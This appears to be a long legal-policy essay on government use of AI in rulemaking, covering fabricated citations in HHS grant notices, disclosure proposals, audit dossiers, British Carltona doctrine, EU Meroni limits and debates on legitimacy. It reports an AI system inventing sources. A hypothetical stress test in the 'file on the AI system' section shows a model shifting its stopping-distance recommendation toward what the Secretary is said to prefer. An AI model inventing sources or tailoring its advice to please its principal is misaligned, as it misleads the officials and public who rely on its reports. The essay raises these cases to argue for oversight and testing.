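Mistakes sometimes reveal that a government document was drafted with AI. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that recipients of grants to prevent teenage pregnancy would have to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. The funding notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the groups and counties suing the department looked up all seven. Two did not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Three others named real authors but the wrong journals, and the articles HHS might have meant did not support its claims.

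Judge Cooper's (2026) *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* granted part of the plaintiffs' request on August 19 and blocked the policy while the case continues. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI generated citations" in an opinion quoted by Public Citizen. He found the policy likely arbitrary and capricious because it imposed requirements that HHS had not explained.

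Cooper inferred the use of AI from the errors, and the case concerned grants, not a regulation. Errors will also reveal AI drafts less often as models invent fewer sources. The plaintiffs could not have learned from seven accurate citations who, or what, had chosen the policy.

### Why challengers can't find the rules

Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because an agency misused AI must first know which rules AI helped write. Agencies do not disclose AI use for particular rules, and readers can easily miss AI-generated text. Bridget Dooling addresses this problem in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

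Courts add to the difficulty by applying the presumption of regularity. Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right* that judges ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about the process it followed, the documents it relied on and its reasons. The presumption spares officials from testifying about every rule they issue. But a challenger normally needs strong evidence of bad faith to overcome it, and the best evidence is usually in the internal documents that the presumption protects. In the humanities case, the government's first set of documents did not mention ChatGPT.

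Dooling accepts that outsiders can legitimately help with rules, and that the public has never known which employee wrote which paragraph. Not knowing mattered less when people could assume that the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and Dooling and Potter warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on them could "hollow out" an agency's capacity to write rules. Dooling now argues that AI undermines the assumption "completely". That is too strong for an agency whose staff choose the policy and rewrite the draft, but outsiders can't tell that agency from one whose staff merely sign the AI's draft.

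### What agencies would have to disclose

Current law requires some disclosure. A 2022 statute requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, but it lists systems, not the rules they helped produce. Under the APA, courts also expect agencies to publish the "critical factual material" behind a proposal and to explain their computer models. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues from these expectations that the public may have a right to learn about AI use in particular rulemakings, but concedes that the duty to disclose may not cover every use. It would probably cover a model that estimated how many crashes a shorter stopping distance prevents, but not one that corrected the preamble's grammar.

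Ascher suggests using the comment process to ask agencies to disclose how they used AI. Agencies must answer significant comments, so an agency that receives a legal argument for disclosure probably has to give a reasoned reply, even if it refuses. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, tried this with a proposed rule on the job protections of career officials. It asked which AI product the agency had used, how the agency had chosen and bought it, and what its training data was. It also asked for the prompts, the outputs and an account of how staff had used and checked them.

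The prompts may be the most revealing item on the list. At a panel that Government Executive covered, the civil rights advocate Jonathan Walter warned that officials could tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race. The agency's published answers might look thorough to anyone who hadn't read the comments, but the prompt would contain the instruction. Agencies would resist releasing prompts because the law often lets them withhold internal deliberations, and they could argue that prompts qualify. If they had to publish every prompt, officials might write prompts with the public in mind and give the real instructions in a meeting.

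Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but Skerry describes its proposals as a "harm-reduction approach" to a practice that has already begun. The first proposal is a clear notice on every document that AI helped to write. If most employees use a chatbot for something, nearly every rule will carry that notice and readers will learn little from it. A more useful notice would state whether the AI system acted as assistant, drafter or recommender, and an agency could write it in a few minutes. Skerry also wants public reports comparing each system's results with those of people doing the same work. These reports would take far more effort but would provide evidence that almost nobody has now.

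There is little official advice on drafting rules with AI. In *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Administrative Conference of the United States warned that AI might displace human discretion and suggested that transparency could help legitimize agencies' systems. Its later advice on algorithmic tools, in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), concerns enforcement. None of this advice binds agencies. In Congress, H.R. 67, which Skerry criticizes, would encourage agencies to use AI on old rules and mass comments.

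### A file on the AI system

Caputo proposes a more systematic form of disclosure, the "Model and System Dossier". An agency would add this file to the administrative record whenever it relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide individual cases. The file would be longer for systems with more influence over important decisions.

Suppose the Transportation Department uses a language model as a recommender for the truck rule, and the model advises a stopping distance of 250 feet instead of 280. The dossier might contain these invented entries:

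| Part of the dossier | Entry for the truck rule |
|---|---|
| Scope and role | Recommends a distance, and the Secretary decides. The Secretary rejected 2 of its last 15 recommendations. |
| Data | Seven years of crash reports. The vendor will not disclose the training data. |
| Performance | Found 188 of 200 relevant brake tests in a trial, but missed most of those on tow trucks. |
| Stress tests | Recommended 250 feet in 17 of 20 runs with neutral instructions, and in 6 of 20 when told that the Secretary prefers light regulation. |
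| Monitoring | Staff rerun 50 fixed tasks every month. |
| Explanations | Gives a source for each factual claim, but no reliable account of how it weighed them. |
| Change log | The vendor replaced the model after the proposal. |
| Responsible officials | Names the people who approve prompts and updates. |
| Vendor terms | The department may test the model but may not publish the vendor's own instructions to it. |

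A trucking association could use several of these entries in court. The stress tests show that the recommendation depends heavily on the model's estimate of what the Secretary wants, so the department would have to show that its actual prompt was neutral. The missing tow truck tests might mean the department ignored an important aspect of the problem.

The table does not include the value of preventing a death, which largely determines whether 250 feet is worth its cost. Caputo warns against "value laundering", in which officials hide a political choice inside a technical system, and would make agencies explain how they set any parameter that reflects a value judgment. A language model may have no such parameter to report, but staff can estimate one by holding the crash evidence constant and raising the cost of brakes until the model changes its advice. If 250 feet prevents 40 more deaths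 a year than 280, and the model switches to 280 once the extra cost passes $400 million a year, it is in effect valuing each prevented death at about $10 million. The Secretary could then decide whether that figure is right.

### When a software update changes a rule

Vendors often replace their models, and Caputo would treat some replacements as changes to the rule itself. An update would be material if it significantly changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or the effects on particular groups. A switch to a different model architecture might also warrant closer scrutiny.

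Suppose the truck rule exempts vehicles that "cannot reasonably comply", and a second AI system decides applications for the exemption. After that system is updated, the department runs 200 old applications through both versions. The old version approves 40 (20 percent) and the new one approves 90 (45 percent). Manufacturers now face a more lenient rule, although the text of the regulation has not changed.

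An update to the recommender would have no such effect once the rule was final, because the distance would stay at 250 feet until the Secretary amended it. Caputo's trigger is therefore most useful for systems that apply a rule. If a new model led the department to change the distance after proposing the rule but before finalizing it, the change's validity would already depend, under existing law, on whether the public could have anticipated it.

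Caputo is less clear about what should follow a material update. In one passage, Caputo says the agency must revise its dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. In another, Caputo says an update that alters the standard in practice amends the rule, so the agency must follow the APA's full notice-and-comment procedure. The first process might take weeks and the second a year. Judges could impose the full procedure if they agreed that the rule had changed. They probably couldn't impose the shorter one, because *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) bars them from adding to the APA's procedural requirements. Congress or the White House would have to create it.

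The department could also stay below any threshold by making a series of small changes. Ten updates that each raised the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points would take it from 20 to 45 percent. The department should therefore compare each new version with the version on which the public commented, not only with the previous one.

A rule could even update automatically. It might require trucks to stop "within the distance that the Department's model publishes each January". The model would then decide the stopping distance each year, without the Secretary or the public taking part.

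Federal law limits a similar practice. Agencies often require companies to follow technical standards written by private engineering bodies, and their rules refer to the standards instead of reprinting them. Under the Office of the Federal Register's regulations, the reference covers only the edition that the Office approved. The agency has to amend its rule before a revised edition binds anyone, which prevents the private body from changing the law on its own.

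The limit applies to publications, and a court might not extend it to software, but the reason for it applies to software too. A rule that referred to one frozen version of a model, with its data and instructions, would come closer to meeting the limit. Even then, the model might give different answers on different runs, or the vendor might withdraw it. Writing "250 feet" into the rule is simpler. The known drawback of the limit is that rules can refer to outdated standards for years because agencies lack the time to amend the rules. AI could help by drafting the yearly amendment, which the Secretary could then propose for comment.

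### Deference to agencies that audit

Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told the same panel that advanced AI systems are a "black box", which makes it hard for a court to judge whether an agency reasoned properly. Caputo would have judges examine the testing instead. If an agency had completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as the tow truck tests, but not by arguing in general that AI is unreliable.

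The presumption should cover only those technical parts. An audit can establish that a model finds brake tests accurately, but not that 250 feet strikes the right balance between safety and cost, or that the Secretary made the choice. When a system failed, judges could order a targeted remedy, such as having the department reconsider the exemptions that the faulty version granted while leaving the 250-foot limit in force.

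Caputo would have units within agencies, inspectors general and GAO do the auditing, with a central office, perhaps within OMB, for the most important systems. All of these except GAO, which is part of the legislative branch, belong to the executive branch, and after *Slaughter* a President has more power to remove officials who produce unwelcome findings. GAO would therefore be the most credible auditor for a system the White House wanted to keep, although it would need more technical staff.

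The reward for auditing may also be too small. An agency that says nothing about AI already benefits from the presumption of regularity, and it avoids giving challengers a record of weaknesses. Deference to audits would persuade agencies to conduct them only if silence became riskier. Congress could require agencies to sign a statement of AI's role in every rule, and judges could withhold the presumption from an agency that signed a false one.

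Another objection is that the scheme adds paperwork to a process that already has too much. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, argue that preambles grew longer because judges' doctrines gave agencies reasons to put more into them. Dossiers could grow the same way. Caputo replies that agencies can reuse an audit. A 2,000-hour audit of a tool that helps with 40 rules comes to 50 hours per rule. But most of that saving disappears if a tool that works well on truck brakes needs a separate audit for air pollution. Caputo concedes that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models.

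### Better records or better decisions

James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, doubts that greater capacity would improve decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Caputo, he argues that officials mostly shape policy outside the public process. If their incentives stay the same, AI will help them produce more convincing justifications for what they already wanted. Suppose a Secretary favors 280 feet to please manufacturers. The department could choose a well-tested model, complete an accurate dossier on it and publish an excellent argument for 280 feet, all without mentioning the manufacturers.

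Broughel also expects AI to weaken the information agencies receive. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. Once anyone can produce one easily, agencies may discount them all, and informed people will have less reason to write. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a good car won't pay a good car's price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

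Some of Broughel's own evidence makes it harder to dismiss published reasons and public comments as a formality. When GAO surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in final rules, though offices have an interest in saying so. The finding also means that AI could damage a public process that has value.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies might stage "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Caputo thinks AI could change officials' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine decisions directly. Caputo's law article describes a system that would let congressional staff query the record of any major rule. An aide could ask which assumptions most affect the cost estimate and learn within minutes that 280 feet is the best choice only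 if preventing a death is worth less than $10 million. The Secretary might then have to defend that figure at a hearing.

This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will read the records, but someone with power over the agency still has to act on them. Caputo concedes that AI can't make reluctant legislators supervise agencies. Broughel has the better argument on the question of records alone.

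### Disapproval, approval and expiry

Congress can already use the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule it dislikes. The Act's fast track protects a resolution of disapproval from a filibuster, so a simple majority can pass it in the Senate. This gives elected legislators a final say without requiring them to spend time on rules they leave alone. But the President can veto the resolution, and few Presidents want to cancel their own administration's rules. Nearly all successful resolutions have therefore come soon after the White House changed parties.

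Congress also can't use a disapproval resolution to correct a bad AI draft, for example by changing 250 feet to 280. Once the resolution has passed, the agency can't reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without new legislation. If Congress struck down the truck rule because the preamble cited an invented brake test, the department might be unable to adopt 250 feet again, even with genuine evidence.

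Under the REINS Act, a proposal that the House has passed in several versions since 2011, a major rule could not take lasting effect unless both chambers approved it and the President signed the resolution. Major rules are generally those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. This would do more than the other legislative checks to restore legitimacy by authorization, because elected members would have voted for the 250 feet itself and not only for a phrase such as "reasonable cost". The House's versions also preserve legal challenges, so a court could still strike down a rule based on invented evidence after Congress had approved it.

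Requiring legislative approval would take up legislators' time. Agencies issue very roughly 100 major rules a year. At two hours of Senate debate each, approving them would take about 200 hours, and AI drafting could increase the number of rules. Members short of time might approve rules they had not read, as the councilors of Porto Alegre approved an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Either chamber could also block a rule by doing nothing, even if no majority opposed it. An agency could use AI to split one expensive rule into several that each fell below the threshold.

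Expiry dates require someone to decide later whether to keep a rule. Agencies already issue some temporary rules, and the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) includes a recommendation on them. Applying expiry to every rule is riskier. Idaho's regulations lapsed each year unless the legislature renewed them, and in 2019 it adjourned without doing so. The whole code of more than 8,000 pages expired, and a check meant to strengthen the legislature instead let the governor decide which parts to reissue.

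Expiry also makes investment harder to plan, since a manufacturer may hesitate to redesign its brakes for a rule that could expire in five years. And AI could turn renewal into a formality by writing hundreds of renewal notices in a day. Congress could limit these problems by putting expiry dates only on major rules for which AI acted as a recommender, and by requiring the agency to compare its forecast with the actual results before renewing a rule. If the Transportation Department had predicted 40 fewer deaths a year and the crash data showed only 10 fewer, the Secretary would have to explain the difference or change the distance.

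## Limits on delegated lawmaking in Britain and Europe

European legislatures also delegate heavily, but their legal systems do not use the intelligible principle test. Some of their limits restrict what powers the legislature may grant, others govern who uses those powers and how, and others let parliaments and courts control the finished rule.

The truck rule can serve as a test case for all of them. Suppose a statute requires a transport minister to set a stopping distance that "protects road users at reasonable cost". A language model recommends 76 meters (250 feet) instead of 85 and drafts the regulation. An official spends half an hour checking the citations. The minister reads the model's two-page summary and signs the regulation, although nobody in the ministry has compared the two distances.

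### What the legislature must decide

Britain has the weakest limits on how much lawmaking power the legislature can delegate. Parliament is sovereign, so judges cannot strike down an Act for delegating too much. Some Acts contain "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Judges tend to read such powers narrowly, but the truck statute clearly lets the minister set the distance.

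Parliamentary committees examine delegated powers while a bill can still change. In March 2026 a Scottish Parliament committee reviewed a UK bill on the legacy of the Northern Ireland conflict and listed who would hold each power, what kind of instrument they would use and which parliamentary procedure would apply. A committee could easily add an entry to such a list on what AI may do.

Article 80 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is stricter. Its drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. A statute that authorizes regulations must therefore specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. The Federal Constitutional Court asks whether people can tell from the statute when the government may use the power and roughly what the regulations may contain. It requires more detail when regulations would restrict basic rights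 more severely. The truck statute would probably pass because its subject, aim and type of limit are clear.

In the European Union, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the legislature delegate rulemaking to the Commission, the EU's executive. The delegation may cover only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration. The Court of Justice applied the same limit in a 2012 case about sea patrols, which arose under an older type of power. The Council, which represents national governments, had adopted rules that let border guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to another country. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices that belonged to the legislature. A stopping distance is probably not essential in this sense, but a model that searches old legislation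 for usable powers might well propose a rule on something that is.

In France, the executive can make some rules without a grant of power from parliament. The 1958 constitution lists the subjects that need a statute and leaves the rest to the executive. In 1919 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had already held that the government could require driving licenses nationwide without a statute.

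In all four systems, the limits on the grant treat the AI-drafted truck rule exactly as they would treat one written by engineers.

### Who must make the rule

The main British rule on who may use a minister's power comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because ministers have too many functions to perform personally, and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. Under the Carltona principle, the official's decision is legally the minister's own, so the official is not acting as a delegate. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) quotes a later case in which the official is described as the minister's "alter ego".

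The truck minister signed the regulation personally, so it does not depend on the Carltona principle. The principle would matter if the ministry let the model issue regulations in the minister's name. Obedience alone would probably not qualify a model to do this, just as it probably would not qualify one as an officer in the United States.

In *Bourgass* (2015), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat prison managers' decisions to keep prisoners in segregation as the Justice Secretary's own. Public Law for Everyone's *Bourgass in the Supreme Court* (2015) explains that the Carltona principle rests on an official's accountability to the minister, and that prison governors did not have the same relationship with the minister as departmental officials. A model is further from that relationship than a governor, because nobody can discipline it or require it to account for itself, and it has no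 legal personality. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales similarly warned that officials cannot assume that Carltona covers an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows "delegation" to a machine. The lecture does not bind any court, but it is the clearest indication of how a senior British judge might approach the question. Casale's *Around the Black Box* (2021) had already proposed using Carltona to challenge machine-learning decisions for which no identifiable human is accountable.

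A decision can be ruled unlawful decades later because the wrong person made it. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, who was then convicted of trying to escape. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the detention and convictions were unlawful because the Secretary of State had to consider such orders personally, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020). Lord Kerr also doubted, in a passage that does not bind later courts, that judges should presume Carltona applies. He would look at the statute's wording and the seriousness of the consequences, according to the UK Supreme Court summary.

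The UK government thinks the *Adams* ruling was wrong, and in November 2025 it told Parliament that two clauses of its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would correct the law retrospectively. Parliament could similarly provide that an AI model's decision counts as the minister's and always has. That would settle the legal question, but the minister would still have to defend a choice that nobody in the department had made.

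It is unclear how far Carltona extends to making regulations even when the decision-maker is human. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* quotes the view, from a New Zealand textbook, that a minister "personally must discharge legislative functions". British practice is looser, and officials sign some routine regulations.

A decision signed by a minister can still be unlawful. British law forbids ministers to fetter their discretion, which means binding themselves in advance so that they no longer consider the case before them. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords let a ministry follow a general policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25, provided it would listen to anyone with something new to say. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. A judge quashed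 a refusal made under this policy because the policy had in effect handed the decision to the agriculture minister.

The truck minister has not adopted such a policy, but if the ministry issued whatever distance the model recommended unless someone found a factual error, the case would be hard to distinguish from *Lavender*. Sales thinks using AI could be lawful where a person exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. The truck minister has the authority but has seen only the model's summary. Sales was mainly discussing decisions about individuals, whose unusual circumstances a rigid system may ignore. That worry carries less weight for regulations, which are meant to be general, although the minister might still need to consider an exception for tow trucks.

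Germany's constitution is more specific about who may receive rulemaking power. Article 80 allows a statute to give it to the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments. They may pass it on only if the statute permits this, and only by issuing a regulation. AI systems are not on the list, so parliament could not give one this power directly by ordinary statute.

In 1994 the German Constitutional Court also ruled that when the whole cabinet adopts a regulation by circulating a draft, ministers cannot approve it merely by failing to object before a deadline. They must receive the necessary information, at least half must take part, and a majority of those must agree. The Court left the regulation in force because the defect had not been obvious. This standard is much stricter than the American ruling that let the Federal Communications Commission approve its helper's figures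 by silence. But the truck minister did sign, and the German ruling does not specify how carefully a minister must read a draft.

### Meroni and the power to say no

The EU's limits on delegating power to outside bodies began with *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own and bring about an "actual transfer of responsibility".

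Later cases relaxed the limit somewhat. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's securities regulator to impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. It reasoned that the legislation set precise conditions and that courts could review the bans.

The decision closest to the truck example concerns a failing Spanish bank, Banco Popular. In June 2017 the EU agency for failing banks adopted a plan to sell it for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same day. The Court held in 2024 that the endorsement gave the plan its legal effect. Since the Commission could object to the agency's discretionary choices, it was responsible for them, which kept the arrangement within the limits set in *Meroni*.

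In the EU version of the truck example, the Commission would take the ministry's place. If it bought the recommendation of 76 meters from a vendor and adopted it after a brief check, it could argue from the Banco Popular case that it had kept the power to refuse. That argument is fairly strong on formal responsibility, but the agency in that case had to apply criteria set by legislation, and the Commission had an observer at its meetings. "Reasonable cost" is a much looser criterion, and nobody observes how a model balances the cost of brakes against the harm from crashes. A court that took the 1958 reasoning in *Meroni* seriously could still find that the model's choice had replaced the Commission's. If the Commission ran the model itself, however, there would be no outside body, and *Meroni* might not apply.

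### The French ruling on self-learning algorithms

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council conditionally upheld a data protection law that let the administration make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The administration must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review, in a case about screening air passengers' data.

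The French ruling covers decisions about individuals, such as a tax bill or a benefit, and does not forbid a ministry from letting a model draft a regulation. But the senators who brought the case did raise rulemaking, arguing that self-learning algorithms would make the executive abandon its power to issue regulations. The Council rejected this argument because the law only let algorithms apply rules and criteria that the administration had defined in advance.

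That answer would not work for a regulation whose content came from the model. The senators' objection would be strongest against a rule that updates automatically, such as one tied to the distance a model calculates each January.

### What the minister must know

British courts have also considered how much a minister must know when making regulations. In *National Association of Health Stores and Another* (2005), health food businesses challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal product, partly because the minister did not know about certain research. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban. It held that ministers need not know everything relevant, but rejected the government's argument that a minister counts as knowing whatever officials know. A minister who decides personally must be briefed on whatever the law makes essential to the decision.

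Under that principle, if the model's two-page summary leaves out a test showing that loaded tow trucks cannot stop in 76 meters, it will not help the ministry that the test was in the model's files. The judges also wrote that they would have wanted to see the briefing itself if the parties had disagreed about its contents, because a government's account of a document may differ from what a court would find in it. A ministry that expects a challenge should therefore keep the model's summary.

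In another line of cases, courts examine whether the minister tried to find out enough. In *Tameside* (1976), the Education Secretary ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them. The House of Lords held his order unlawful. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who relies on AI must also investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, and must do so more thoroughly the more the decision depends on it.

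On this view, the truck minister should at least have asked how often the model misses relevant brake tests. The case is stronger because "reasonable cost" gives the minister wide discretion, and judges have said that broader powers make good information more important. However, they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when a minister relies heavily on a model, information about that model may be essential to a rational decision. This is plausible, but a ministry that had tested the model beforehand would probably survive such a challenge even though nobody had compared 76 meters with 85.

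EU law has a similar duty of careful examination. In 1991 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that made a German university pay import duty on an electron microscope. The Commission always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information, and nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences. The same complaint would easily apply to a model nobody had tested on brakes. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, stress that existing requirements of legality and accountability still apply when European administrations automate decisions.

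Even a well-informed official may struggle to show what influenced a model. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, gives the example of a spousal visa. The couple's relationship is relevant and the applicant's hair color is not, but it may be impossible to establish that an AI system ignored hair color. An error in the system's output could then make the human decision based on it unlawful too.

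### Control after signature

British ministers lay most important regulations before Parliament. Under the negative procedure, a regulation stands unless either House votes against it within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve it. Under either procedure, the Houses can almost never amend the text, so members who object to one detail would have to reject the whole regulation. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Some rules outside this system also get little attention. The Hansard Society's *Who Controls UK Immigration Law?* describes ministers rewriting key immigration rules with minimal scrutiny.

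Parliament's committees examine regulations more closely. A joint committee checks whether they exceed the minister's powers or contain drafting defects, and a House of Lords committee considers their policy. Neither committee would necessarily learn that a model had chosen the distance, and a model may be particularly good at writing the clear explanatory memorandum that these committees want.

In the EU, either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act under Article 290, usually within two months, or revoke the delegated power altogether. If neither objects, the act takes effect, as in Britain's negative procedure. Objections are rare, and blocking an act requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. In Germany, by contrast, many regulations can take effect only if the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments,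 votes for them.

Courts can strike down regulations in all four systems, sometimes for reasons unrelated to policy. Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law requires regulations to cite their legal basis, and in 1999 the Constitutional Court struck down a regulation on battery hens partly because it lacked a citation. The official might catch that kind of error in a half-hour review.

British judges have also protected people's chance to answer the evidence against them. The government encouraged a manufacturer of oral snuff to open a British factory, then banned the product on expert scientific advice that it would not disclose. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte United States Tobacco* (1990), the court called it "unfair and unlawful" to conceal this advice, which had led directly to the ban. Britain has no general equivalent of notice and comment, and the snuff manufacturer's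 position was unusual. But a brake manufacturer facing ruin could argue from this case that the ministry must disclose the model's analysis before acting.

### Britain's unfinished framework

British courts have decided few cases on government AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, Tomlinson and McGurk write that the government is introducing AI quickly without knowing how judges will apply existing law to it. The official register lists more than 100 systems, including one that looks for anomalies in tax returns. The legal uncertainty is a risk for departments too. In one of the rare cases about automated decisions, a department argued that losing could disrupt much of its operations. Tomlinson and McGurk see the government moving from "wait and see" toward a British legal framework, with the Law Commission apparently leading the work.

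The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls public bodies' use of automated systems "the most significant current challenge in public law". It says the law has not settled whether a public body may use such a system to perform a given statutory function. The Commission's project will first identify important systems and the legal barriers they face. It may then recommend a general statute, separate reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice. The Commission has apparently not published any proposals yet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) still described the law on AI as "patchy and confused".

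Parliament has added safeguards for automated decisions, including rights to human intervention and to contest the result. They have applied since February 2026, but only to significant decisions that use personal data and are made without meaningful human involvement. The truck regulation uses no personal data, so the safeguards would not apply even if the model had issued it alone.

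## Whether good results can make machine-written rules legitimate

Most American and European legal limits on delegation concern who makes a rule and how. A supporter of AI could reply that people need safe trucks more than they need a minister who has personally compared two distances. If a model's rules saved more lives for the same money, those results might give the rules enough legitimacy to make up for weaker authorization and procedure.

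### The case for AI rulemaking

A fair test compares AI with the officials who make rules now, not with ideal ones. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) describes how officials get tired, favor evidence that confirms their beliefs, and suppress doubts to keep a group together. It cites estimates that algorithms could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42 percent with no change in crime, and increase the number of water polluters that inspectors identify by up to 600 percent.

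AI could also make treatment more consistent. Coglianese cites a Social Security office where judges' approval rates for disability claims ranged from under 10 percent to over 90. A single algorithm would apply one standard to every claim.

AI might produce rules that fit their purpose more closely. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) gives the example of a 1960 regulation that stopped airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because of the risk of heart attacks. Many older pilots were at lower risk than younger ones, but age was easy to check. Suppose 1,000 pilots are over 60 and 50 of them are at high risk. The age limit grounds all 1,000, while a rule based on a model's analysis of medical records might ground only 145, including 45 of the 50. The other 855 could keep working, though 5 of them would be at high risk.

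Coglianese's most ambitious claim is that algorithms would serve elected bodies more faithfully than officials do. An algorithm has no career or personal finances, so nobody could bribe it or sway it in favor of the industry it regulates.

This case is strong where people agree on the goal and can measure success. Coglianese and Lai's figures come from such tasks. Later events can show whether a defendant committed a crime or a factory broke the law, but not whether preventing a death was worth $13 million or whether saving 855 careers was worth leaving 5 high-risk pilots in the air. Bell accepts that AI can't resolve questions of value like these. Crash data could show how well a model had served a value that Congress had fixed, but if the model chose the value itself, its results would be good only by its own standard.

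Coglianese's claim about faithful service also holds only if the designers are accountable to the public and the goal they set fits the statute. Lobbyists can't bribe a model, but they can try to influence the official who writes its prompt or the vendor who trains it. Watchdogs would have fewer people to watch, but each of those people would have more power than one engineer in a large department.

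### Reasons that citizens can examine

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a government must treat people as equals and also let them see that it does, because they disagree about justice and often misjudge one another's interests. Other theorists have built on this idea an objection to official decisions by machine learning:

1. Unelected officials have authority only because they serve the ends that elected lawmakers chose.
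2. Citizens can check this only if officials publish reasons that connect each decision to those ends.
3. Machine-learning systems reach their outputs through statistical patterns that nobody can fully follow.
4. Decisions that rest on such outputs alone therefore lack democratic legitimacy, even if they are accurate.

Part of this objection fits decisions about individuals better than regulations. It would be unfair to fine a driver for speeding just because drivers of similar cars often speed, but a general rule has to rest on statistics. The Transportation Department could properly use average crash rates to set a stopping distance.

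Bell nevertheless thinks that a rule needs an intuitive link between what it targets and the harm it prevents. Suppose a model finds that trucks with chrome bumpers crash more often, and proposes requiring them to stop within a shorter distance. Even if the pattern held up, truckers could fairly object that nobody had explained what chrome has to do with braking.

Human officials are opaque too, and the preambles to their rules often leave out their real reasons. Citizens need an argument and evidence that they can test against the statute, not access to an official's private motives. An AI-written rule could meet that standard if the agency published the whole case for it, including the value it put on preventing a death.

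The theorists who raise the objection would allow some opaque systems, as long as officials publicly justify adopting them and humans hear appeals. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests similar substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain every output, such as published principles for the system and a reliable way to challenge it. These substitutes suit a program that makes millions of small decisions. An agency issues far fewer regulations, and each binds everyone it covers, so the agency has little excuse for not explaining each one.

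### Room for participation

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* starts from the premise that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand how they are made. Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so it threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms make good decisions. The argument is modeled on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better is not enough to give anyone the right to rule.

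Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Unrelated products sit side by side, so workers can't find an item without the software's directions. They know the system is efficient, but they can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more about a system than its general purpose. They must be able to question the factors behind its decisions, though they don't have to trace every calculation.

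By that standard, much ordinary rulemaking looks poor, because few truckers will ever read a 200-page preamble. But their association can hire an engineer to read it, find a faulty brake test and challenge it. Participation in rulemaking has long depended on such intermediaries. AI would damage that participation if even the engineer couldn't work out what evidence might change the result.

Danaher counts better results in favor of governments using algorithms. Fairness is another point in favor, since a carefully designed system might avoid some human prejudice. Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, but doubts that any compromise would preserve participation without sacrificing something else of value.

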